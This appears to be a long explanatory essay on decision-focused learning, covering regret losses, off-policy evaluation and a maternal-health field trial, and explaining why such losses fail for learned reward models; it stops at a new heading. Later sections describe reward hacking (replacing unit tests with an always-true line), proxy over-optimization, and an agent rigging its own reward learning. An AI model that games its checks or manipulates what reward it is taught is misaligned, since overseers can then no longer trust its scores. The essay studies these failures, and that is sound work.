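# Why decision losses for learned environment models do not carry over directly to learned reward models

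## What does a decision loss measure when the environment model is learned?

Planning requires a model of how the world responds to actions and an objective that ranks the results. A warden who plans patrols against poachers knows the objective, which is to remove snares, but has to estimate from past patrols where the snares will be. Most people train models for such estimates to be accurate. Decision-focused learning instead trains them on the quality of the decisions they lead to, scored against what really happened. Researchers in operations research and machine learning developed it mostly for problems like the warden's, where the goal is clear but the environment is uncertain.

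Sometimes the objective is the uncertain part. Engineers who want a machine to act as people would wish often cannot write that wish as a formula, so they fit a reward model to human behaviour or judgments and plan with it. A decision loss does not carry over directly to training this reward model, even though the decisions still matter more than the numbers behind them. To see why, one has to know what the loss measures for learned environment models, where it works.

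### Return, occupancy and regret

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. In state s, the decision-maker picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its return J(π) is the average total discounted reward from following it. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1.

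There is another way to write the return. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action:

y(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return is the inner product of these frequencies with the reward, J(π) = Σ r(s, a) y(s, a), where the sum runs over all states and actions. The dynamics and policy determine how often each state-action pair occurs, and the reward determines how much each occurrence contributes to the return.

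Regret, the standard decision loss, is the best policy's return minus the chosen policy's return, both measured under the true dynamics and true reward. A planner may therefore have zero regret with a poor model and high regret with a fairly good one.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field and contrasts two ways of training a predictive model. In two-stage learning, the modeller first fits the model with an ordinary accuracy loss, such as squared error or negative log-likelihood, and then passes its output to a planner. In decision-focused learning, the planner is part of the training loop, and the loss is the regret of the plan it produces. A perfect prediction would minimize both losses, but real models always make some errors, and the choice of loss determines where they make them.

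### A bridge and a bypass

A delivery van can cross a bridge or take a bypass. The bridge saves 10 minutes if it is clear and loses 10 if it is blocked. The bypass always saves 4. If the forecast probability of a blockage is p, the bridge's expected saving is 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p minutes, so a planner picks the bridge whenever p is below 0.3.

Suppose the true chance is 0.5. With a forecast of 0.25, the bridge has an expected saving of 5 minutes, so the van takes it. The bridge actually saves 0 minutes on average, while the bypass would have saved 4, so the regret is 4 minutes. A forecast of 0.9 has a larger error, 0.4 instead of 0.25, but it sends the van over the bypass, so the regret is zero.

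An accuracy loss ranks the two forecasts in the opposite order. The average negative log-likelihood is 0.84 for the forecast of 0.25 and 1.20 for the forecast of 0.9, so a two-stage learner limited to these two would choose 0.25 and lose four minutes a trip. Mandi and colleagues make the same point with a knapsack problem, in which greatly overestimating the value of an item that already belongs in the knapsack does not change the selection, but a small error near the cut-off can. The forecast of 0.9 still does not describe the bridge well, and it could mislead a planner who faced different pay-offs.

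The loss is usable because a dispatcher can estimate the gap between 5 and 0 from records, without knowing that the true chance of a block is 0.5. The dispatcher only needs a log of the minutes that each past trip over the bridge saved or lost. About half the entries will be +10 and half −10, so their average will be near 0. Comparing that average with the predicted 5 shows that the forecast misdirected the van.

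### From features to a gradient

Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MDPs from Features*, turned this idea into a training method for MDPs whose policies come from reinforcement learning. The method starts from a set of training MDPs. In our example, each MDP is a conservation park with features x, such as its terrain, and a log of past patrols. Some of its parameters, θ, are missing, for example the probability that a poacher sets a snare at a given site.

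A predictive model with weights w predicts θ from the features. A reinforcement learning algorithm then solves the predicted MDP to get a policy π(θ). An evaluation scores that policy using a log of patrols that rangers walked in the same park, and training adjusts w to raise the score. At test time, new parks have features but no usable log, so both prediction and planning have to rely on the features alone.

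Evaluating π(θ) is the delicate step because nobody has tried it in the park, and the log comes from the policy the rangers followed. Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy to estimate the reward a new policy would have received. It reweights the logged trajectories so that those full of choices the new policy would often make count for more, and those full of choices it would avoid count for little.

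Suppose the van's drivers tossed a coin on each of 100 trips, crossing the bridge 50 times (25 clear, 25 blocked) and taking the bypass 50 times. To score the policy "always take the bridge", we weight each trip by the policy's probability of the logged choice divided by the drivers' probability. Every bridge trip gets weight 1/0.5 = 2 and every bypass trip gets weight 0. The weighted average saving is 0. The same calculation for "always take the bypass" gives 4.

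With many steps the weight of trajectory i at time t is the product of such ratios up to that time, ρᵢₜ, and the estimate that Wang and colleagues use is

value of π = Σₜ γᵗ · (Σᵢ ρᵢₜ rᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ ρᵢₜ)

Here rᵢₜ is the logged reward. Each logged trajectory is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the formula averages the rewards, so it can't be used without them. The products of ratios can vary so much between trajectories that a handful determine the whole estimate. Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the effective number of trajectories shrinks. Reweighting doesn't help if the log lacks the relevant choices altogether. If the drivers had never crossed the bridge, their records would give no estimate for it.

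Training needs to know how the score changes with the weights of the predictive model. The chain rule splits this into three factors:

dEval/dw = dEval/dπ · dπ/dθ · dθ/dw

The factor dθ/dw is the effect of the weights on the predicted parameters, and standard software computes it. The factor dEval/dπ is the effect of the policy on its score, and it follows from the evaluation formula. The middle factor, dπ/dθ, is the effect of the parameters on the planned policy, and computing it requires differentiating through the planner.

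If a planner always picks the action it predicts is best, its regret has no useful derivative. The van's regret is 4 for every forecast below 0.3 and 0 for every forecast above it, so a small change in the forecast usually has no effect. Wang and colleagues therefore assume a policy that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as one with some randomness. Suppose the van takes the bridge with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−(6 − 20p)/5)), where 6 − 20p is the predicted advantage of the bridge over the bypass. At p = 0.25, q is 0.55 and the true average saving is 1.8 minutes. Raising the forecast by 0.01 raises that saving by about 0.04 minutes, so the gradient pushes the forecast up. It keeps pushing the forecast past the true value of 0.5 towards 1, though more and more weakly.

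For a general MDP, Wang and colleagues derive the middle factor, dπ/dθ, from the optimality condition. If π(θ) maximizes the predicted return, the derivative of that return with respect to the policy is zero, and it stays zero as θ changes. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives dπ/dθ = −A⁻¹B, where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the predicted return with respect to the policy, and B is the matrix of mixed derivatives with respect to the policy and parameters. A parallel derivation minimizes the error in the Bellman equation, the recursive equation that the values of states satisfy. A and B both involve averages over all possible trajectories, which Wang and colleagues estimate without bias from simulated trajectories.

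The simulated trajectories come from the predicted MDP, but the evaluation uses only logged trajectories. The learned dynamics therefore determine how the policy would change if a parameter changed, and the logged outcomes determine whether that change is an improvement.

When the policy is a neural network, A has a row and a column for each of the network's weights, so it is too large to invert. One remedy is to replace A with a multiple of the identity matrix, which is fast but crude. A better one is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to a low-rank part computed from the sampled trajectories. The sum can then be inverted quickly with the Woodbury formula. Wang and colleagues also add the ordinary predictive loss with a weight of 0.1, because it is less affected by sampling noise and makes training more stable.

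### Snares and tuberculosis

They tried the method on two synthetic problems with unknown dynamics. A third problem, a gridworld with unknown rewards, is relevant to learned rewards. In the snare problem, a park has 20 sites, and a poacher sets a snare at each site with an unknown probability per time step. A ranger visits one site at a time, earns 1 for finding and removing a snare and −1 for finding none, and learns nothing about the other sites. In the tuberculosis problem, a health worker looks after 5 patients for 30 days and can check on one each day, which makes that patient more likely to take the medicine. The reward is the number of patients who take it.

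In both problems, a random neural network turned the true parameters into features, and the researchers added noise so the parameters could not be recovered exactly. They used seven MDPs for training, one for validation and two for testing, with 100 trajectories each, and averaged over 30 runs. The logs came from either random or near-optimal behaviour. The scores are off-policy estimates on the test MDPs, and higher is better.

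| Training method | Snares, random logs | Snares, near-optimal logs | Tuberculosis, random logs | Tuberculosis, near-optimal logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 38.7 ± 1.6 |
| Policy gradient, identity | −0.1 ± 0.3 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 40.7 ± 1.7 |
| Bellman, identity | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 39.1 ± 1.7 | 40.8 ± 1.7 |
| Policy gradient, low-rank | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 40.8 ± 1.7 |
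| Bellman, low-rank | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 38.6 ± 1.6 | 41.1 ± 1.7 |

Both low-rank variants beat two-stage learning in every column. The identity variants did worse than two-stage learning on the snare problem, and the policy-gradient one did much worse with random logs, scoring below zero. On tuberculosis the identity approximation did no harm, and one identity variant had the best score with random logs. Wang and colleagues speculate that its noisier gradient sometimes helps training escape a poor local optimum. So even with the right objective, training can do worse than two-stage learning if the gradient through the planner is poor.

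The margins are reason for some caution. The tuberculosis gains range from two to a little over three points, and each score has an uncertainty of about 1.6. The clearest separation in the table is for the policy-gradient variant with low-rank correction on near-optimal snare logs. The test score also has the same form as the quantity that decision-focused learning maximizes in training, which may favor that method somewhat. A field trial avoids this problem because it counts what people do.

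### Service calls in a maternal health programme

The best field evidence comes from India, where the non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of them drop out within three months. Health workers can personally telephone some of the women to encourage them, but only a few hundred a week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of SAHELI, the system that chooses whom to call. SAHELI went into use in April 2022 with a two-stage model, later moved to a decision-focused one, and has reached more than 350,000 mothers in total.

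SAHELI models each woman as a small MDP. Her state in a given week is 1 if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds and 0 otherwise, and the reward equals the state. A neural network predicts her unknown transition probabilities, with and without a call, from her age, income, education and similar features. A problem with many small MDPs that all keep changing while a planner can act on only a few is called a restless multi-armed bandit. The planner ranks the women by the Whittle index, which measures how much a call now would be worth, and the health workers call those at the top.

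Differentiating exactly through a planner for hundreds of linked MDPs is impractical, because the computation grows exponentially with their number. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that the Whittle index can be differentiated, because it is the solution to a small system of linear equations in the transition probabilities. They also replaced the hard cut-off between women who get a call and women who do not with a smooth one. In a simulation on programme data, with 18 calls a week among 639 women over seven weeks, two-stage learning had the better predictive loss, but it led to about 15 extra messages heard, no more than random calls did, while decision-focused learning led to about 50.

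Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, then ran the comparison in the field, in what they believe was the first real-world study of decision-focused learning. They divided 9,000 women into three equal groups. One group received no calls, a two-stage model chose whom to call in the second, and a decision-focused model chose whom to call in the third. Each model picked 300 women a week for six weeks, and the researchers followed everyone for four more weeks.

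Listening fell in every group, as it usually does. Over the ten weeks, the women who received no calls accumulated 1,765 engagement drops, counting one drop for each week in which a woman who listened at the start no longer did. Compared with no calls, the decision-focused calls prevented 560 drops (31%) and the two-stage calls prevented 181 (10%). The retrospective at one point describes the 560 as the difference between the decision-focused and two-stage groups, but that difference is 379. Only the decision-focused group's reduction was statistically significant.

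Finding a significant result in one arm and an insignificant one in the other does not test the difference between them. The retrospective also describes an earlier pilot with 23,003 women, in which a two-stage model cut engagement drops by 32% relative to no calls. Since the two-stage method achieved 32% in one study and 10% in the next, its effect is uncertain, and so is any lead over it. Still, the field result is in the same direction as the simulation result, and there is a plausible reason for it. Only 3% of the transitions in the training data followed a call. An accuracy loss therefore mostly reflects the other 97%, while the choice of whom to call depends on the difference that a call makes. Verma and colleagues' analysis of the trial found that the decision-focused model had learned to identify the women who gain most from a call.

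The system's designers chose listening as the reward, so the decision loss does not measure whether listening leads to better health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) studied that question in a separate trial with 34,453 women, reported in *Beyond Listenership*. They compared decision-focused calls with no calls, so their results have no bearing on two-stage learning. In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who received calls were still taking calcium after delivery, against 24.4% of those who did not (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). Women who received calls also scored higher on their answers about the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). The researchers highlight these three results from 23 survey questions, and about one of the 23 would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. They found no significant difference in the third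 cohort, whose members already listened more.

### Training with the true parameters on file

Current work has moved towards gradients that take less computation and are better behaved. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) plans directly in terms of the occupancy measure. The best policy is then the solution to a linear program that chooses non-negative frequencies y to maximize the inner product of reward and y, subject to one balance equation per state. Each equation requires the total frequency of a state to equal its starting probability plus the discounted flow into it. The predicted dynamics enter the program through these equations. Differentiating the solution requires inverting a matrix with one row per state, whereas the earlier approach needed one row per state-action pair.

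In this formulation, true rewards do not correct a score whose frequencies come from the wrong dynamics. In the van example, under the forecast of 0.25, the predicted occupancy of the bridge plan assigns 0.75 to a clear crossing and 0.25 to a blocked one. Weighting the true rewards by these frequencies gives 7.5 − 2.5 = 5, the same false prediction as before. Zhao and colleagues therefore add terms to the loss that penalize any occupancy that violates the balance equations of the true MDP, and they prove that the true parameters then minimize the loss. To reduce the jumps that occur when the best plan switches, they also average over solutions to randomly compressed versions of the constraints, though the proof does not automatically cover that step.

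The experiments covered three tasks: inventory control, a walk along a cliff edge in changing weather, and CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole. The best decision-focused variants had lower average regret than two-stage learning on all three. The gain was modest on inventory, where two-stage learning already did well. On CartPole, regret was about 45 for two-stage learning, 10 for an older-style decision-focused baseline, and 3 for the new method with a compressed state space. On an inventory problem with 101 states, the compressed version also trained about 40 times faster than the older style.

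All this assumes, as Zhao and colleagues state, that every training example pairs the features with the true reward and transition probabilities of its MDP, so the regret of any predicted policy can be calculated. At test time, only the features are available. CartPole relaxes the assumption for the dynamics, because the learner has only a log of observed transitions. Each entry in that log still includes the reward, which is the cosine of the pole's angle.

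## Why does the same loss fail when the reward is learned?

Every decision loss described so far depends on a recorded reward, such as the minutes a trip saved, the snares a ranger removed or the angle of a pole. When engineers learn a reward from people, their logs contain what the machine did and what happened next, but not how good it was, so they cannot calculate regret.

### A robot with three plans

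A delivery robot in an office building can follow one of three plans. Plan A saves 10 minutes a day and involves 4 close passes by people. Plan B saves 6 minutes and involves 1 close pass. Plan C, the current routine, saves no time and involves no close passes.

Suppose one close pass is as bad as losing 2 minutes. The true reward then gives minutes saved a weight of 1 and close passes a weight of −2. A is worth 10 − 8 = 2, B is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and C is worth 0, so the robot should follow B. But the engineers don't know these weights. They fit a reward model to human data and get weights of 1 and −1, which score A at 6, B at 5 and C at 0, so the robot follows A. Its true regret is 4 − 2 = 2.

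| Learned weights | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Plan chosen | True regret | Regret by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 6 | 5 | 0 | A | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −2), the true ones | 2 | 4 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −5) | −10 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −7) | −18 | −1 | 0 | C | 4 | 0 |

A decision loss would be as useful here as it was for the van. A weight of −5 leads to the right plan and a weight of −1 doesn't, even though −5 is off by 3 and −1 by only 1. Any penalty between 4/3 and 6 minutes per close pass leads to plan B. Engineers could train the weights into that range and stop if they had the true-regret column, but they have only the last column.

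The van's dispatcher found the bad forecast by comparing a predicted saving of 5 minutes with a logged average of about 0. The same check would not reveal the robot engineers' error. After a month of plan A, their log contains 10 minutes saved and 4 close passes a day, and applying the learned weights to these figures gives 6, all as they expected. Even ten years of logs would give the same result, because the engineers are wrong about how much a close pass matters, and no sensor on the robot measures that. People might complain or step aside, and their reactions are evidence about the true weights, but the engineers can turn those reactions into a score only by assuming how they relate to what people want.

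### Regret by the learned reward's own measure

The zeros in the last column aren't a peculiarity of the example. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one, and π(r̂) for the policy that an exact planner finds for r̂. With J as the return, measured by the reward in its subscript, the true regret is

J_r(π(r)) − J_r(π(r̂))

Someone who doesn't know r can only put r̂ in its place, which gives

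J_r̂(π(r̂)) − J_r̂(π(r̂)) = 0

This is the self-scored regret. It is zero for every r̂, even one that rewards the robot for brushing against people, because the best policy under r̂ has no regret when scored with r̂. A loss that is zero everywhere has a zero gradient, so training never changes the weights.

With an inexact planner, the self-scored regret can be positive, but it then measures the planner's error. Training could reduce this regret by moving to rewards that are easier to plan for. A reward that gives every plan the same score would reduce it to zero, because every plan would be optimal.

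Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's return from old logs, has the same problem because it averages logged rewards, which are missing here. Engineers could fill them in with values from r̂, but the average would then estimate the return under r̂. More data would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the true return.

Researchers who work on unknown rewards still define regret with the true reward. For example, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about a learner that chooses which demonstrations to request from an expert. The paper defines regret as the best policy's value minus the value of the learner's policy, both under the true reward r, which the learner is trying to infer.

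### What the dynamics fix and what they leave open

Occupancy measures make it clearer why experience corrects one kind of error but not the other. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In a finite MDP, the dynamics determine which occupancy measures are possible. These form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A reward is a linear function on this polytope. Planning means finding a point where the function is highest, and at least one such point is always a corner.

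If we plot minutes saved against close passes, the robot's three plans are the points (10, 4), (6, 1) and (0, 0). By choosing among the plans at random, the robot can average any point in the triangle between them. The building and the robot's motors determine the triangle, and the weights determine which corner has the highest reward.

If the engineers misjudge the dynamics, they draw a corner in the wrong place. For example, they might believe that plan A involves only 1 close pass, and running plan A for a day would correct them. If they misjudge the weights, they draw every corner in the right place but rank them wrongly. Running a plan wouldn't correct this mistake, because it shows only where that plan's corner is.

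The main obstacle is that the engineers need the true weights to compute the regret. The gradient is also a problem, because the robot's plan, like the van's route, changes only in jumps. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same happens in any linear program whose unknown parameters affect only the objective. Smoothing the choice would solve the gradient problem, as it did for the van.

Without a true score, the engineers also can't see the damage from optimizing the learned reward too hard. Suppose the robot chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(β × learned score), where β sets how strongly it pursues the learned reward. At β = 0 it picks at random, and its average true reward is 2. At β = 0.5 the average is about 2.7, because the robot mostly avoids the useless plan C. As β grows further, the robot increasingly chooses A over B, and the average falls back to 2. The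 average learned score keeps rising, from 3.7 to 5.5 to 6, so the engineers would think the robot was still improving.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens. They generated gridworlds, cliff walks, random MDPs and tree-shaped MDPs, drew a true reward for each, and blended it with a second random reward to make a series of imperfect proxies. They optimized each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return ended up below a level it had reached earlier. That share depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it doesn't predict the rate in any real system. They could measure this drop only because they had drawn the true rewards themselves.

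### Maximizing the predicted return

Decision-focused learning often maximizes the return of the chosen policy instead of minimizing regret. The two are equivalent when the objective is known, because the best possible return is then a constant. But when the reward is learned, the best possible return changes with it, so a learner can raise the predicted return by scaling up the reward. Multiplying the robot's reward weights by 10 raises the predicted return of plan A from 6 to 60 without changing the robot's behavior.

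Karwowski and colleagues prove that, ignoring the components of the rewards that no choice of policy can affect, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when the angle between them is zero. Decisions therefore depend on the reward's direction and not on its length. The predicted return grows with the length, so a learner that maximizes this return increases the length, which has no effect on behaviour.

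Fixing the length of the robot's weights doesn't help much. If the length must be 1, the highest predicted return comes from pointing the weights at the corner furthest from the origin, which is plan A. The weights are then about (0.93, 0.37) and give a score of 10.8. The learned reward now increases with each close pass. The weights depend on what the building allows in large quantities, and the calculation used no information about what people want.

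In practice, engineers tie the reward to what people say or do, which prevents simple inflation unless the learner can influence what people say. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to value and adopts whichever reward the parent names. The banker's reward is worth 10 and the doctor's is worth 1, because banking offers easier rewards. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so if it maximizes the return under the reward it will end up with, it asks the mother. Likewise, a robot that could choose whom to ask about close passes would get the highest return by asking the person who minds them least.

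Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change the reward it expects to learn. They show that a learner with a riggable process may take actions that are certain to lower its return under every candidate reward, if those actions make it more likely to learn a reward that is easier to earn. An agent can still manipulate the process when its actions leave the expected reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The two rewards remain equally likely, but the agent should swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The agent can't manipulate the process in this way if the reward depends only on facts about the environment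 that it can discover but not change. Even then, the predicted return doesn't measure whether the reward is right.

### Learned objectives with a record

An obvious objection is that decision-focused methods often learn objectives. In the field's textbook problem, a shipper predicts the travel cost of each road and plans a route, so the unknown costs make up the objective.

The shipper, however, finds out the real costs afterwards. Once the cost of every road on a given day is recorded, anyone can add up the cost of any route, including those that no truck took. Recent methods still rely on such records. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) defines regret by the realized parameters of each past problem, and it trains on contexts and realized parameters, without any examples of good decisions. Someone who learns a reward from demonstrations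 has the decisions but not the parameters. In *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) make the same distinction. They study inverse optimization, which infers the objective of an optimization problem from observed solutions, and they note that decision-focused methods require past objective functions as training data, which their own setting doesn't provide.

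Whether a decision loss works depends on what someone has recorded, not on whether the unknown quantity is called a reward. At least four kinds of learned reward can be scored even though the learner doesn't know them at the start.

### Rewards written in the log

The gridworld that Wang and colleagues used alongside the snare and tuberculosis problems is the most direct example, because only its rewards are unknown. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and has 20 steps. At each step, it can move in one of four directions or stay put. A safe cell in the top right corner gives a reward of about 5. Of the cells in between, about 80% give rewards scattered around 0, and the other 20% are cliffs that give about −10. The agent doesn't know which cells are cliffs. It has 16 noisy features for each cell and must learn from other grids how such features relate to rewards.

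The logs from the training grids record the reward at every step. If the model predicts 0 for a cell where earlier agents lost 10 points, the log shows that the prediction is wrong, just as the van's log did for the bridge forecast. Two-stage learning uses the logged rewards to compute a squared error, and decision-focused learning uses them to estimate the return of the planned policy. The scores below are off-policy estimates on new grids.

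| Training method | Random logs | Near-optimal logs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | −12.0 ± 1.3 | 4.2 ± 0.8 |
| Policy gradient, identity | −11.7 ± 1.2 | 5.7 ± 0.8 |
| Bellman, identity | −9.6 ± 1.4 | 4.6 ± 0.7 |
| Policy gradient, low-rank | −11.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 0.8 |
| Bellman, low-rank | −11.3 ± 1.4 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |

All four decision-focused variants beat two-stage learning in both columns, though every gap is less than twice the stated uncertainty. The snare results are stronger evidence that the method improves decisions, but these results do show that a decision loss can train a reward model when the data include rewards.

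If the logs contained the paths but not the rewards, as is the case for the robot's engineers, we could compute neither the squared error nor the off-policy estimate. The near-optimal paths would still give some evidence about the rewards, since they mostly avoid the cliffs, but using that evidence requires assuming that whoever walked them was acting competently.

The engineers could ask passers-by to rate each encounter from 0 to 10, add the ratings to the log, and train on them as the recorded reward. But the loss would then measure how well the robot collects high ratings, and it would measure regret only if the ratings are what the engineers want to maximize. The gridworld doesn't have this problem because its logged reward is the objective by construction.

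### Rewards for the action taken

A log often contains only the reward for the chosen action. A website that shows a visitor one advertisement records whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. The shipper's method fails here because no list of costs gives the value of every option. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (Tan and Frazier, 2024) presents a regret loss for this situation when the choice is between two actions.

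They match each record with the most similar record in which the other action was taken. Suppose one visitor saw the first advertisement and spent $5, while the most similar visitor who saw the second spent $2. If the two visitors are alike enough, choosing the second advertisement for either of them would cost about $3. The loss for the pair is

|y₁ − y₂| / (1 + exp(k · sign(y₁ − y₂) · (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)))

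where y₁ and y₂ are the recorded rewards, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the predicted ones, and k controls how sharp the function is. With k = 5, a model that predicts the first advertisement to be better by $1 has a loss of about $0.02. A model that predicts the second to be better by $1 has a loss of about $2.98. For large k, the loss is nearly the regret itself.

Squared error can mislead here because it counts errors that don't affect the choice. If some visitors spend more whichever advertisement they see, a model with limited capacity may use it to predict who those visitors are, and get the difference between the advertisements wrong. Tan and Frazier prove that with perfectly matched pairs, their loss leads to the lowest regret the model class allows as the data grow. It also beat squared error in their tests on a healthcare benchmark and on Yahoo news recommendations. The approach assumes that similar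 visitors really are comparable, which is safest if the website chose the advertisements at random.

Tan and Frazier mention fine-tuning language models as a modern example, since a model has to choose the completion with the highest reward without knowing the reward function. Their loss would apply if the data contained a reliable numerical reward for each completion. When people only say which of two completions they prefer, the data don't include the reward values y₁ and y₂, so we can't calculate how much worse a wrong choice is.

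### An attacker's reward

A learner can also estimate someone else's reward to predict what that person will do. In a security game, a defender spreads limited protection over several targets, and an attacker who knows the coverage picks one to attack. The defender knows how bad each loss would be but not how much the attacker values each target. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) trained a model of the attacker's values, using the defender's expected payoff as the training objective.

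Their simplest example has three targets that matter equally to the defender, who can fully protect one target or divide the protection. The attacker's values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the best defence covers each of the first two targets half the time and ignores the third. An estimate of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leads to the same defence, although it is quite wrong about every target. An estimate of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24 is much closer to the truth, but it leads the defender to move some protection to the third target and cover each of the others only 44% of the time. The attacker still attacks one of those two, and succeeds with probability 0.56 instead of 0.5. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) had earlier given a theoretical explanation of why predicting an attacker accurately isn't enough to find the best defence.

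To train on the expected payoff, Perrault and colleagues have to estimate how an attacker would react to a defence that nobody has tried. They assume that the attacker chooses target i with a probability proportional to exp(w·pᵢ + φᵢ), where pᵢ is the target's coverage, φᵢ is its appeal, and w is a negative number that they can estimate separately. Suppose w is −4, and attackers chose two targets equally often when the first was covered 75% of the time and the second 25%. The first target's appeal must then be higher by 4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2 to make up for the extra protection. With equal coverage, it would attract e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 88% of the attacks. The calculation works because the attackers are somewhat random, whereas perfectly rational attackers would reveal only their favourite target.

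The researchers tested the method on data from an earlier experiment in which people played the attacker, with 44 games with 8 targets and 44 with 24. Training on the defender's payoff led to better defences than two-stage learning for most amounts of training data. The difference was statistically significant for 24 targets and borderline for 8. The payoff-trained model predicted attacks less accurately, with 2–20% higher cross-entropy. In simulations, it made larger errors on targets that hardly affected the defender's payoff and smaller errors on those that affected it more. One limitation is that the scores for the human data also rely on the assumed formula, fitted to the attacks in the test games.

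The attacker's reward can be scored here because it is part of the dynamics. It helps predict what happens after the defender acts, and the defender's own payoff measures how good that outcome is. A delivery robot could likewise use a model of people's wishes to predict who will step aside in a corridor, and we could check its logs to see whether those predictions led to delays. If the robot instead adopts those wishes as its goal, the model can't be scored this way, because there is no separate payoff to judge the result by.

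### Rewards that serve a known goal

A reward can also be a training aid. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what rewards evolution would produce in an animal that has to learn during its lifetime. They defined fitness as a function that scores the animal's whole history, and the optimal reward as the one that leads a given learning agent to the highest average fitness over a range of environments. This criterion is a decision loss for a reward, and they could compute it because they had specified fitness themselves.

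In one experiment, an agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every time step in which it isn't hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers had agents learn with each of 3,240 reward functions for 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalized thirst even though thirst doesn't appear in the fitness function. Many such rewards led to more fitness than the best reward based on hunger alone, but rewards that made drinking too attractive kept the agents from eating.

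In a second experiment, food was hidden in boxes. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, so for the first 10,000 steps no behaviour could earn any fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions slightly rewarded opening a box. Agents trained with it learned to open boxes before any food appeared, so they could eat as soon as it did.

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) distinguishes two rewards in the general problem. The designer uses an objective reward to evaluate behaviour, but may give the agent a different reward because an agent with limited computing power can score better on the objective reward that way. The learned reward is only a means to that end, so the designer can judge it by how well the resulting behaviour scores on the objective reward.

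Developers are in a similar position when they train language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs with tests. They can learn a reward for the intermediate steps and judge it by how many final answers are correct. This works only if the check measures the real goal. *Reward Function Design*, an online introduction to the subject, gives the example of a system that earns points when its code passes unit tests and can get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true". Such a checker is itself an imperfect proxy, so an agent can score well on it while its true regret is high.

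The robot's engineers have no such outer goal. They could pick one, such as minimizing monthly complaints, but they would still have to decide how many complaints a saved minute is worth, which is the problem they started with.

### Which data allow which loss

The table lists the cases with a usable decision loss first, then those without one. People's demonstrations, comparisons and judgments do provide a loss, but it measures how well the learned reward fits what they did or said. Drawing conclusions about true regret from that fit requires a further argument.

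| What the learner observes | Example | Loss the learner can compute |
|---|---|---|
| The full objective of each past problem | Yesterday's cost for every road | Exact regret of any decision |
| States, actions and the reward of every step | Wang and colleagues' gridworld | Estimated return of a new policy, if the log covers its choices |
| The reward of the action taken | Tan and Frazier's advertisements | Approximate regret, if matched cases are comparable |
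| Another agent's choices, with the learner's own payoff known | Perrault and colleagues' security games | Estimated own payoff, if the model of the other agent's reactions holds |
| A score for the whole behaviour from a known outer goal | Singh and colleagues' fitness function; tasks with checkable answers | The outer score itself |
| States and actions without rewards | The delivery robot's log | Accuracy of the predicted dynamics; self-scored regret, which is always zero |
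| People's demonstrations | A person steering the robot | Suboptimality loss: how far the demonstration falls short of the best plan according to the learned reward |
| People's comparisons | "B is better than A" | Accuracy of the predicted comparisons |
| People's judgments of regret | "A was much worse than it could have been" | Accuracy of the predicted judgments |

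## Can demonstrations bound regret under a reward nobody observes?

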